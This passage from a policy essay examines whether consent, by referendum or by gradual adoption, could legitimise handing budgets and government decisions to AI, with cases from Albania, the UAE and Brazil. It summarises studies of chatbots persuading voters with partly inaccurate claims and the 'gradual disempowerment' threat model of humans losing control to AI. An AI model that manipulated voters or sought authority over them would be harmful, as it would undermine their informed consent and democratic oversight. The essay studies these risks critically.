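Version C would probably be unconstitutional in Germany. In a 2011 ruling on aid to Greece, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may not hand its responsibility for the budget to others through open-ended authorisations.

Rousseau would reject both Germany's unamendable clauses and version C, because he thinks no fundamental law can bind the people as a whole, "not even the social contract itself". But unlike version C, the German clauses remove one option, ending self-government, to keep the others open. The Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it with a constitution they freely adopt, although lawyers dispute whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles.

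### People who never voted

Even a unanimous referendum would leave out everyone too young to vote. Suppose the country has 10 million voters, and each year 200,000 young people gain the vote while 200,000 of the original voters die. After ten years, a fifth of the electorate has never voted on the AI system. After thirty years, the newcomers outnumber the original voters by 6 million to 4 million.

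Locke writes in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a man cannot "by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". But he lets a father attach conditions to the land his children will inherit, including membership of a particular country. If voters could attach such a condition to a whole national territory, the rule would protect almost no children, because every child needs somewhere to live. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, Locke's view that each generation should control its own political future especially interested the American revolutionaries. One of them, Thomas Jefferson, calculated in 1789 that a constitution should expire after 19 years, when most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead.

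The usual reply is that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. No living American voted for the original constitution, but few people think this makes it void. Earlier generations also leave behind debts, dams and borders. If all this is acceptable, it seems arbitrary to object only to a budget set by AI.

The reply is right that later generations can't demand to start with no inherited constraints. But an ordinary constitution passes power on to them. Today's Americans didn't choose to have a Senate, but they choose the senators, and they can amend the constitution, although with great difficulty. A government that borrows for fifty years leaves its successors poorer, but they still decide what to cut and whom to tax. Under Version C, they have no say in the budget. Version C also can't be defended in the same way as the German clauses, because it doesn't protect anyone's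 power to decide.

Version A avoids nearly all of these objections because each new parliament can end the arrangement. The main remaining worry is Newman's, that people may stop wanting to use that right.

Version B is harder to judge. Mill cites the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time. Ten years is well within Jefferson's 19, and governments sometimes sign longer contracts. But nobody can end the arrangement during those ten years, however badly it goes, and people who come of age in the first year are 28 before parliament may vote on repeal. Repeal then takes a two-thirds vote, which is a common requirement for constitutional changes but usually protects a system in which voters can replace whoever holds power. Here it would let a minority in parliament keep a ruler that the majority wanted to remove.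 A law that lapsed after ten years unless a majority renewed it would give the system the same time to prove itself without this drawback. Germany's experience after 1933 suggests that even an end date offers little protection unless someone other than the ruler can enforce it.

Under version C, the first voters' consent could justify the AI system's authority only while people remained free to withdraw that consent. A later majority that voted to repeal the law would be acting illegally but would probably have the better moral claim. Rousseau pointed out that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary. Likewise, if each generation could reject version C, it would become something close to version A.

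## When consent to rule by AI would be informed and free

Version A of the budget law lets people withdraw their consent, but that doesn't show they gave it properly. A patient may sign a consent form without reading it, or because the surgeon lied about the risks, and in either case the signature does little to justify the surgery. Voters in a referendum on AI rule could be uninformed or deceived in the same way, and their votes would also bind other people.

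### What a valid yes requires

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for valid consent. People must communicate their consent, act without coercion, have true and complete beliefs, be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention, and meet legal requirements such as a minimum age. The party receiving their consent must not have them under its power or mislead them.

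A well-run secret ballot meets some of these criteria easily, because it records a clear answer and makes it hard to threaten individual voters. It doesn't ensure that voters understood the question, that nobody manipulated them, or that they had a reasonable alternative. A vote also raises the question of standing, which is whether those who vote yes are entitled to consent for everyone the decision affects.

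### What voters would have to know

Large AI models are too complex for anyone to explain fully, even the engineers who trained them, and developers often keep details secret. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) compares authorising someone to use power in secret with consenting to an act without knowing what it is. Parliament could deal with the secrecy by refusing to buy from developers who won't disclose how they built their systems, but the models would still be too complex to explain fully.

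Lazar thinks citizens can give informed authorisation even when a system is complex. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power properly. For that, citizens need to know which rules and evidence a system uses and who is responsible for it, but they don't need to follow its calculations. One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The scheme applied an income-averaging rule that it should not have used, and anyone could understand that error once the rule became public.

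In the budget referendum, voters would need to know at least:

- which decisions the system would make and which would stay with parliament
- what goals it would pursue, and who chose them
- how it did in trials, including its worst mistakes
- who could alter or replace the model
- how people could challenge its decisions, and how parliament could end the arrangement

A campaign would probably neglect what happens if the model is replaced. If voters approve one model and the developer installs another the following spring, they have not given informed consent to the new one, because they know nothing about it. The law could require parliament to approve each new model.

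Some ignorance would remain, but people can consent to things that nobody fully understands. Lazar considers the objection that most patients would prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A national budget is much harder to test, since nobody can run a controlled trial on thousands of countries.

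Voters could still knowingly take a chance on the system if officials told them how little anyone knew. It would be much easier to take that chance sensibly with the housing budget for four years than with the whole budget for ever, because with the first, voters can form some idea of the worst that could happen.

Lazar thinks a community that relies on a system it can't understand is less self-determining, even if the results are good. In the same way, someone who lives by their horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But voters could understand this loss too and accept it in exchange for better budgets.

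### How far chatbots can move opinion

Much of what voters knew about the proposal would come from a campaign, and chatbots are effective campaigners. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 people. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

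The shift reached double digits when the team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the test had only about 500 participants, according to Scientific American. But a referendum on AI rule would resemble the ballot measure more than the presidential race, because fewer voters would have firm, long-held opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o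 remained after a month.

Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. But under those conditions about 30 per cent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and earned bonuses for success. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. That advantage therefore probably came from supplying more information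 than a person can type.

In a follow-up with the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that changes many people's opinions won't necessarily change how they vote.

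Persuasion by AI is not automatically manipulation. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with true and relevant facts has improved their consent. The danger comes from false claims, one-sided selection of facts and a purpose the voter doesn't know about, and people are bad at spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (correlation 0.05).

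A warning can reduce the influence of a chatbot whose purpose is hidden. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots that argued about housing policy and other political topics. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate. Opinions moved by about 8.4 points without a warning and roughly half as much with one. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference. A referendum law could require such a notice at almost no cost, though about half the persuasive effect would remain.

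The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers who had agreed to a political conversation. In an ordinary campaign, many people would close the chat after one message, and they would also hear from the other side.

### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody has told them to persuade. Just before the November 2026 American midterm elections, McQue reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). In a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users said they used them to search for information.

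Such mistakes are fairly common. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29 per cent were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 per cent could have seriously misled a voter. One model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

These errors were on questions whose answers election officials publish. How an AI budget would affect hospitals is a much harder question, and a voter who asks it may have no official page to check the reply against.

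Purpose-built chatbots can do better. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), BallotBot, which answers questions about California ballot measures, improved voters' ability to answer complex questions by 18 per cent, and less educated people benefited strongly. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that its users were about half as likely as readers of the traditional voter guide to be highly confident in wrong answers. That is especially useful in a referendum on something unfamiliar, because voters need to notice what they don't know.

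### Asking an AI whether AI should rule

Suppose 10 million people are about to vote on version C, the law that nobody can repeal. 4.9 million lean towards yes and 5.1 million towards no. A fifth of those leaning towards no, or 1.02 million people, ask a chatbot what to do, and it recommends yes. If one in ten of them follows its advice and nobody moves the other way, 102,000 people switch to yes and the law passes by 4,000 votes.

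If these changes of mind faded as quickly as the average shift in opinion did in the 2026 experiments, only about 15,000 of the 102,000 would still support the law within a year, and it would have lost its majority. Opponents could press for repeal under version A, but under version C a few minutes of conversation would have settled the matter permanently.

The chatbot might be right, but its recommendation doesn't help voters tell a good system from a bad one if both would recommend approval. Voters would learn more from a recommendation to vote no if the developer stood to gain from a yes, just as people take notice when a car dealer tells them not to buy.

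The chatbot's developer may well have an interest in the result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. If a company hoping to run the budget also supplied the chatbot that half the country used, its customers would be like a client who asks a solicitor whether to leave the solicitor their house. The client may have good reasons to do so, but a court would want to know whether anyone else had advised them.

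Voters may treat a chatbot that recommends rule by AI as a neutral adviser, particularly if it has just given them good advice about something else, such as a tenancy agreement. A defender of the vote could answer that politicians also recommend themselves, and nobody thinks this invalidates an election. But voters know that politicians are seeking office, and they usually hear from their opponents too.

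Using a rival company's chatbot would help if that company had nothing to gain, but every AI company might gain from a law that made AI government normal. A voter would be safer asking a chatbot for the best case on each side, with sources, and checking the important claims elsewhere. The voter would then be getting help from the AI but still making the decision. Few people may take the trouble, which is a reason for an independent body to publish the checked claims before the vote.

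### When the old government no longer works

Even fully informed voters may have little choice. Lazar argues that consent is effective only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that people who click "accept" on a digital platform often lack one, because leaving the digital world would mean giving up too much.

A government could put a whole country in this position through neglect. Suppose caseworkers at a housing office take twelve weeks to decide an application. The government stops replacing caseworkers who leave, and over ten years the wait grows to forty weeks. It then proposes an AI system that takes two weeks, and 70 per cent of voters approve. A family in a shelter would be sensible to vote yes. But voters could choose only between two weeks and forty, although a properly staffed office could have decided in twelve. Some voters would have waited the extra ten weeks for a caseworker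 they could argue with.

Singh asks whether a desperate person's consent is valid. Desperation alone can't invalidate consent, or nobody with a burst appendix could agree to surgery, but it matters who caused the desperation. A surgeon who finds a patient in agony may rely on the patient's consent, but someone who sinks your boat and sells you a seat in theirs may not rely on yours. Most failing institutions fall between these cases, with a mixture of bad luck, incompetence and deliberate cuts. Whatever the cause, the government could put a costed plan to repair the human-run institution on the ballot. If it refuses, voters have some reason to suspect that it fears they would choose the repair.

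Long neglect can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People who have written to their representatives for twenty years without an answer may likewise decide that they never cared about having representatives.

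It is hard to tell whether people have stopped wanting something because they can't have it or because they have learned more about it. Someone who stops attending council meetings may have adapted to being ignored or may have found the meetings dull. One test is to make the missing option available. For example, the government could restore the caseworkers in ten districts for two years and then ask residents which system they preferred. If they still chose the AI, it would be much harder to dismiss their preference as resignation.

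People who grew up with elections may value them partly because they have never known anything else, so the suspicion that people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances doesn't by itself count against AI rule. It would also be perverse to discount the votes of the people the old government treated worst. Improving their options before the vote respects them more than questioning their choices afterwards.

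### Consent on other people's behalf

Lazar also objects to consent as a basis for digital power because one person's consent affects people who never gave theirs. When users share their data with a company, the company can draw conclusions about people who didn't share theirs. For example, if nine of the ten households on a landing give a housing system their income and rent, the system can estimate the tenth household's fairly accurately. The nine households have the authority to accept this intrusion for themselves but not for their neighbour.

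This objection would rule out nearly all politics if it were applied without limits, since every tax falls on some people who voted against it. Lazar's argument is limited to private companies that claim authority from their terms and conditions, and Lazar thinks the right to govern should come from democratic authorisation instead. A referendum is much closer to democratic authorisation than clicking to accept terms is, because the tenth household also gets a vote.

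But having a vote doesn't fully protect the tenth household. Suppose the AI system would move €50 million a year from sixteen of the forty housing districts to the other twenty-four, and the twenty-four outvote the sixteen. The yes voters have mainly agreed to a cost that other people will pay. Switzerland and Australia guard against something similar by requiring constitutional changes to win a majority of cantons or states as well as a majority of voters. A national vote on AI rule could have a similar requirement, though it would let a minority of voters block a change that would help most people.

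A referendum excludes children, foreign residents, and people in other countries whose lives the budget affects. Ordinary elections exclude them too, but voters in a later election can correct a mistake that harmed the people excluded.

### The people who lose the vote

Democracies depend on what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of the losing side to accept a result as legitimate. The term is slightly misleading because people who voted against a budget drawn up by an AI haven't consented to it the way a patient consents to surgery, though they may accept the procedure that produced it.

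In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make such acceptance easier. An AI interviewer talked with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on three work-related topics, including the minimum wage. Their system then displayed the interviewees as figures on a chart, placed by how strongly the AI predicted they would support a proposal, such as a $30-an-hour minimum wage. Users could click on a figure to read about that person's experiences and hear them in the person's own voice.

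The researchers recruited 181 people online and randomly varied whether they did the interview and whether they saw the chart. All of them encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust and understanding, and saw the other participants as more rational and worthy of respect. The chart didn't consistently make them more curious about other people or more willing to engage with them, because seeing opposing views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

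This is encouraging for AI as an aid to human decisions but weak evidence about AI rule. The sample was small, and nobody's wages depended on the result. The experiment also measured perceived legitimacy, and a government could use the same technique to make people feel better about a bad decision. A family that loses its housing money may accept the loss more easily after hearing from a family that gained, even if the formula was biased.

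### Better ways of asking

Some proposals would give the public more say in how AI systems behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a written "constitution", a list of principles for the models to follow. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that such a document lacks democratic legitimacy if a company writes it alone. Abiri proposes that the public help draft one through hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies, and that every frontier model in the country be trained on it.

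In the budget referendum, this would mostly help voters understand the system. They could read that it must give priority to families in shelters, and object before it took office. Taking part in the drafting would also give people who might later lose out some say in the rules. But Abiri accepts that published principles do little to explain individual decisions, and the proposal assumes that training on a constitution works. Even a well-drafted constitution would leave voters without an alternative if the human budget office had already collapsed. People could also help write an AI system's rules without agreeing that it should govern them.

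Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that people should get reasons they can understand and a real chance to have decisions reviewed. These demands are sensible, but Abiri's aim is perceived legitimacy, meaning that the public sees authority as rightful. An unjust system could also satisfy the public, so reviewers would need the power to overturn its decisions as well as explain them.

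Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and discuss an issue before making recommendations, could address more of the conditions. An assembly could question the system's developers and its critics, and insist that the ballot include a plan to repair the human institutions. But as Fulay and colleagues note, assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a country of 10 million voters, an assembly of 150 would include about one voter in 67,000, and its members could inform the other voters but not consent on their behalf.

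AI could let far more people deliberate, since the MIT team's AI interviewer completed more than 90 interviews in two days. But using AI this way also creates another opportunity for manipulation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines how participants could write comments to distort the consensus statement an AI produces from everyone's contributions. A group that wanted AI rule, or wanted to stop it, would have a reason to do this.

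### Elected governments rarely get valid consent either

A supporter of AI rule can fairly object that no elected government has ever met these conditions. Many voters know little about the parties' programmes, campaigns mislead them, and nobody can opt out of having a government. Singh summarises a related criticism of Locke by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Because Locke counted living in a country as tacit consent, people who refused consent were still subject to the same laws as everyone else. Pitkin concluded that the moral character of a government matters more than whether its subjects have consented.

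Human decision-makers can also be opaque. Lazar answers that institutions can still show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the authority to decide, without anyone having to know what an official was thinking. AI systems could in principle meet the same demands, and a well-documented program may meet them better than a secretive ministry, so this answer doesn't always favour humans.

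The complaint shows that perfect consent is too high a standard. But regular elections partly make up for the weakness of each vote, because someone who believed a false promise in one election can vote differently in the next, and the opposition has a strong incentive to point out that the promise was false. The harder a choice is to correct, the more people need to know before they make it, which is why a hospital explains the risks and gets explicit consent before removing a kidney.

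Supporters of AI rule can judge consent to it by the standard used for ordinary elections only if they also accept regular votes on whether to keep the system. In the first vote, people would be judging a kind of government that none of them had lived under. They would be much better informed in a second vote four years later, provided that a human budget office still existed for them to choose instead.

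## How authority can pass to AI without a vote

A government could give an AI system much the same authority through purchases, staffing plans and software updates as through a referendum, but without offering voters a proposal they could reject. For example, a housing office might buy a system that sorts applications by date, and the next version might rank them by need. After complaints about inconsistency, managers ask staff to write a paragraph whenever they depart from the ranking. A few years later, managers start counting those departures against staff in their annual reviews. Each step is ordinary management, but by the end the ranking determines who gets a flat.

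### A state that needs fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that something like this could happen to a whole state. They start from the explicit influence citizens have on their government, mainly through voting, and the implicit influence that comes from the state's need for people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. They follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

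AI could weaken the implicit kind of influence without anyone intending it. Officials adopt AI systems because they are cheaper, faster and more consistent than clerks, and because rival countries are adopting them too. Rulers also have reason to prefer a system under their control because it won't build its own power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. As AI takes over more of the work, the state needs fewer people to do it, and a government risks less by ignoring its citizens. The paper's closest existing example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and so can listen less to its taxpayers.

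Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, €80 billion from people's wages and spending and €20 billion from companies run largely by AI. A general strike that halved the revenue from wages and spending would cost the government €40 billion. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it €10 billion and AI systems could keep most offices open during the strike, though elections might take place on schedule in both cases.

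In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and services improve, and politicians still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the more extreme one, the state treats people as a nuisance and stops protecting even their basic freedoms. The milder outcome is much easier to believe because it mostly extends what governments already do. The extreme one also requires voters, courts and officials to fail to stop the process over many years.

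Neither outcome requires a hostile AI, because each system might do exactly what its users ask. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes a hypothetical AI that acts in humanity's best interests but still leaves people without control of their lives. It compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. But a conservatorship normally begins with a court hearing where the person can object, and people who lost control gradually, through software updates, would have no such hearing.

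### Would people notice?

People can notice authority passing to AI and stop it, as they have before, but correction can come slowly. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how the Dutch authorities used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits and falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, a scandal that helped to bring down the government in 2021. The families fought for years before the government resigned, and the prime minister's party won the election two months later. They also had an obvious injury to complain about, while people who get the right flat in two weeks have much less reason to ask who chose it.

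Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because the companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. They also want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, though they concede that this is difficult. It may not be difficult in a single office. Suppose officials change 900 of a system's 10,000 recommendations in its first year and only 40 in its sixth. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by slipping in fifty deliberately wrong recommendations. If the officials catch three of them rather than 45, the decisions have passed from them to the system.

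Different parts of society might keep one another in check, with the state regulating companies and voters disciplining the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of influence can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public attitudes. Fixing one part can also put more strain on another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Checks can therefore fail, but they may also hold, since people who depend on public money can be a formidable voting bloc.

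A harder objection is that being useful to the state has never reliably given people political power. Slaves and serfs were indispensable and had almost none. Pensioners mostly don't work, but elected governments fear them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. So people might keep their political power long after they lose their economic importance.

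Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only because officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Those people might refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election, but machines under its control might not refuse. Norway is a test of what happens when a state needs less tax money from its citizens, but the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it. No country has tried governing without people, so the evidence for the paper's central claim comes entirely from analogy. The analogy is strongest for countries where democracy is already weak.

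### Governed with AI

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI has entered American government "largely without our notice or consent". They give examples from all three branches. Private insurers use algorithms to approve and deny treatment, including for people covered by Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. In 2025, the agency that runs Medicare announced a scheme that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for "wasteful" services. Judges have asked chatbots what words in statutes mean, and may not have to disclose it. In state legislatures, 20 per cent of staff reported using AI by the end of 2024, and another 40 per cent were considering it.

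Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already governed with AI but won't be fully governed by it anytime soon, which in this report's terms is assistance. The Medicare scheme shows how easily that can change. Officials chose the goal of paying for less waste, but somebody has to decide what counts as waste in each case. If software makes that decision thousands of times, its answers become the policy. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical review of the pair's work, makes the related point that implementing a policy creates and changes it as often as it executes it.

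The complaint that voters never consented to the government's use of AI is weaker than the complaint that they weren't told about it. Voters never approved the government's earlier computers or filing systems either, and few people think they should have. Voters elect politicians to run the administration, but they can't hold a politician responsible for a change they haven't heard about.

Andrew Sorota, who heads research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, thinks representative politics has already prepared people to defer to AI. Citizens state their preferences every few years, while politicians, regulators and experts make the daily decisions. Under what Sorota calls this "paradigm of deference", people learn to leave complicated questions to specialists, even when the questions are really about right and wrong, so they can easily accept a neutral-looking algorithm in the specialists' place.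 *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026) similarly argues that democratic decay and AI both produce deference and passivity.

Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in democracies are less accepting of AI in general than people elsewhere, which casts doubt on Sorota's argument that voting for representatives has trained the public to defer to machines. Sorota also explains populism as resentment of distant rulers who don't listen, but people who resent their rulers haven't learned to defer very well, and may put up with decisions for years and then revolt.

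Sorota is more convincing about officials. An office with a backlog adopts an algorithm because it seems objective. The algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and the clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the office discourages this and partly because the clerk "has forgotten how". Sorota thinks that explaining the algorithm better wouldn't solve the problem, because the decision would still be imposed on people.

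### One question at a time

Individuals can also hand over their judgement gradually. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an automated classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their values with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, someone might ask whether their partner is manipulative, accept Claude's answer, and send a break-up message it wrote.

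Severe cases were rare. The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted values in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. A service with 10 million conversations a day would still have about 7,700 a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Milder cases were much more common. The rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study couldn't establish why.

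Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had actually sent words or made choices that weren't really their own. Some people apparently regret handing over a decision, but only after acting on it.

The study offers little evidence about politics, however. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult message hasn't agreed to let it write tax law. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see a conversation but not what the user did next. They also studied only one company's product, and the way their classifier identified distorted value judgements is open to argument.

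Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the UK around the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In separate experiments, they found that chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. This is a good use of AI, and voters still make the choice themselves.

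Some voters want a chatbot to recommend a party. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. More than half the time, the chatbots named one of the same two parties as the best match, whatever views the imaginary voter held. A chatbot with a hidden bias could push a large part of the electorate in one direction while each voter thought the advice was personal, whereas a bad newspaper column reaches only its own readers, who usually know its politics. The chatbot's advice might then determine who governs, even though nobody had given it any authority.

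### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians find documents on the government's e-Albania website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", Tirana Times (2025) reported. Albania had held its parliamentary election in May, so voters had no chance to judge the appointment. The government had already been using AI, with less publicity, to translate Albanian laws and align them with EU law, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026).

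The legal basis for appointing Diella, Albania's AI minister, was weak. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was not on the list of ministers when the president approved the cabinet on 15 September. The decree only made Rama responsible for Diella. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin, called the appointment symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18.

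On 18 September, Rama gave the floor to Diella in parliament, and an avatar in traditional dress appeared on the screens. Its speech included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, because the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

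People have continued to make the decisions. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and the government had not disclosed what data Diella used or who supervised it. More than a year later, the government was still describing plans. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* records Rama's presentation of a new procurement model. In it, the government promises that people will still make the decisions, and Rama announces that work on the new electronic system is ready to begin. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the target for bringing AI into procurement was autumn 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, called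 Gjoni.

The plans give Diella a larger role than the promise of human decisions suggests. It would collect each company's records from more than 40 public registers, which could save paperwork. It would also oversee the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids, and these stages often settle who wins. If the specification for a hospital scanner describes a machine that only one company makes, the official who signs the contract has nothing left to decide. Officials could therefore keep the formal power to decide while the software made most of the real choices. Rama said in Paris that he aimed to run procurement entirely with AI.

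Parliament, which ought to supervise all this, is also due to get AI assistants. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the government planned to have 83 of them working for members of parliament by the end of 2026. They would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest how to respond. Members could therefore question the government about its AI system using questions that another government AI system had drafted.

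The promise of incorruptible tenders also depends on the people behind the software. Prosecutors are investigating the government agency that developed Diella and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). As of August 2026, none of the accused had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the affair overshadowed Diella's first anniversary. The case shows that giving the job to a machine moves the temptation to the people who build and maintain it, though it doesn't prove that Diella is corrupt.

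Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) explains that the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to Diella in October 2026, finding that the disputed provisions did not lay down general legal rules. That reasoning suggests how authority could pass to AI without a constitutional ruling. If each step is too minor to count as a legal rule, opponents may have nothing to challenge until the system is already making the decisions, and by then the rules that matter could be in a software contract and a user manual.

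### Laws that machines draft

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that links federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, tracks the laws' effects and suggests changes. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Two months later, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

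The AI's role is officially assistance, because the rulers still approve the laws. But an adviser that decides which laws need changing has some control over the agenda, like a civil servant who chooses which files reach the minister. Another difference from Albania is that Emirati citizens elect only half the members of a federal council that advises on legislation, so they never held most of the authority that AI might acquire there. This is also why the rulers can adopt the system quickly.

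In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, an elected councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. He revealed ChatGPT's role only after the proposal had become law, and said it would never have reached a vote if he had told them earlier.

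The councillors still made the decision by vote, and they could have rejected a bad law whoever wrote it. But they had no chance to consider whether they wanted chatbots to draft their laws, and Rosário's success gave other politicians a reason to try the same thing. Legislatures have long passed bills that politicians put their names to but officials and lobbyists wrote. Disclosing that a chatbot drafted a bill would take almost no effort and would let members look harder at a text that nobody had thought through.

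### Does going along count as consent?

A government that had automated itself step by step could argue that nobody objected. John Locke offers some support for this argument in the *Second Treatise of Government*, where he writes that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey it, even by taking a lodging for a week or travelling freely on the highway. By the same reasoning, applying for a flat through an AI-run website should also count as tacit consent.

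But Locke's traveller consents to obey the existing government, not to a change in who governs. Later in the same work, Locke argues that when people make laws without being appointed by the public, those laws have no authority and nobody has to obey them. He was thinking of usurping kings, but the argument depends only on the missing appointment, so it also applies to software. Tacit consent might therefore oblige an applicant to follow the housing rules that parliament made, but it would not authorise the ranking system to replace them.

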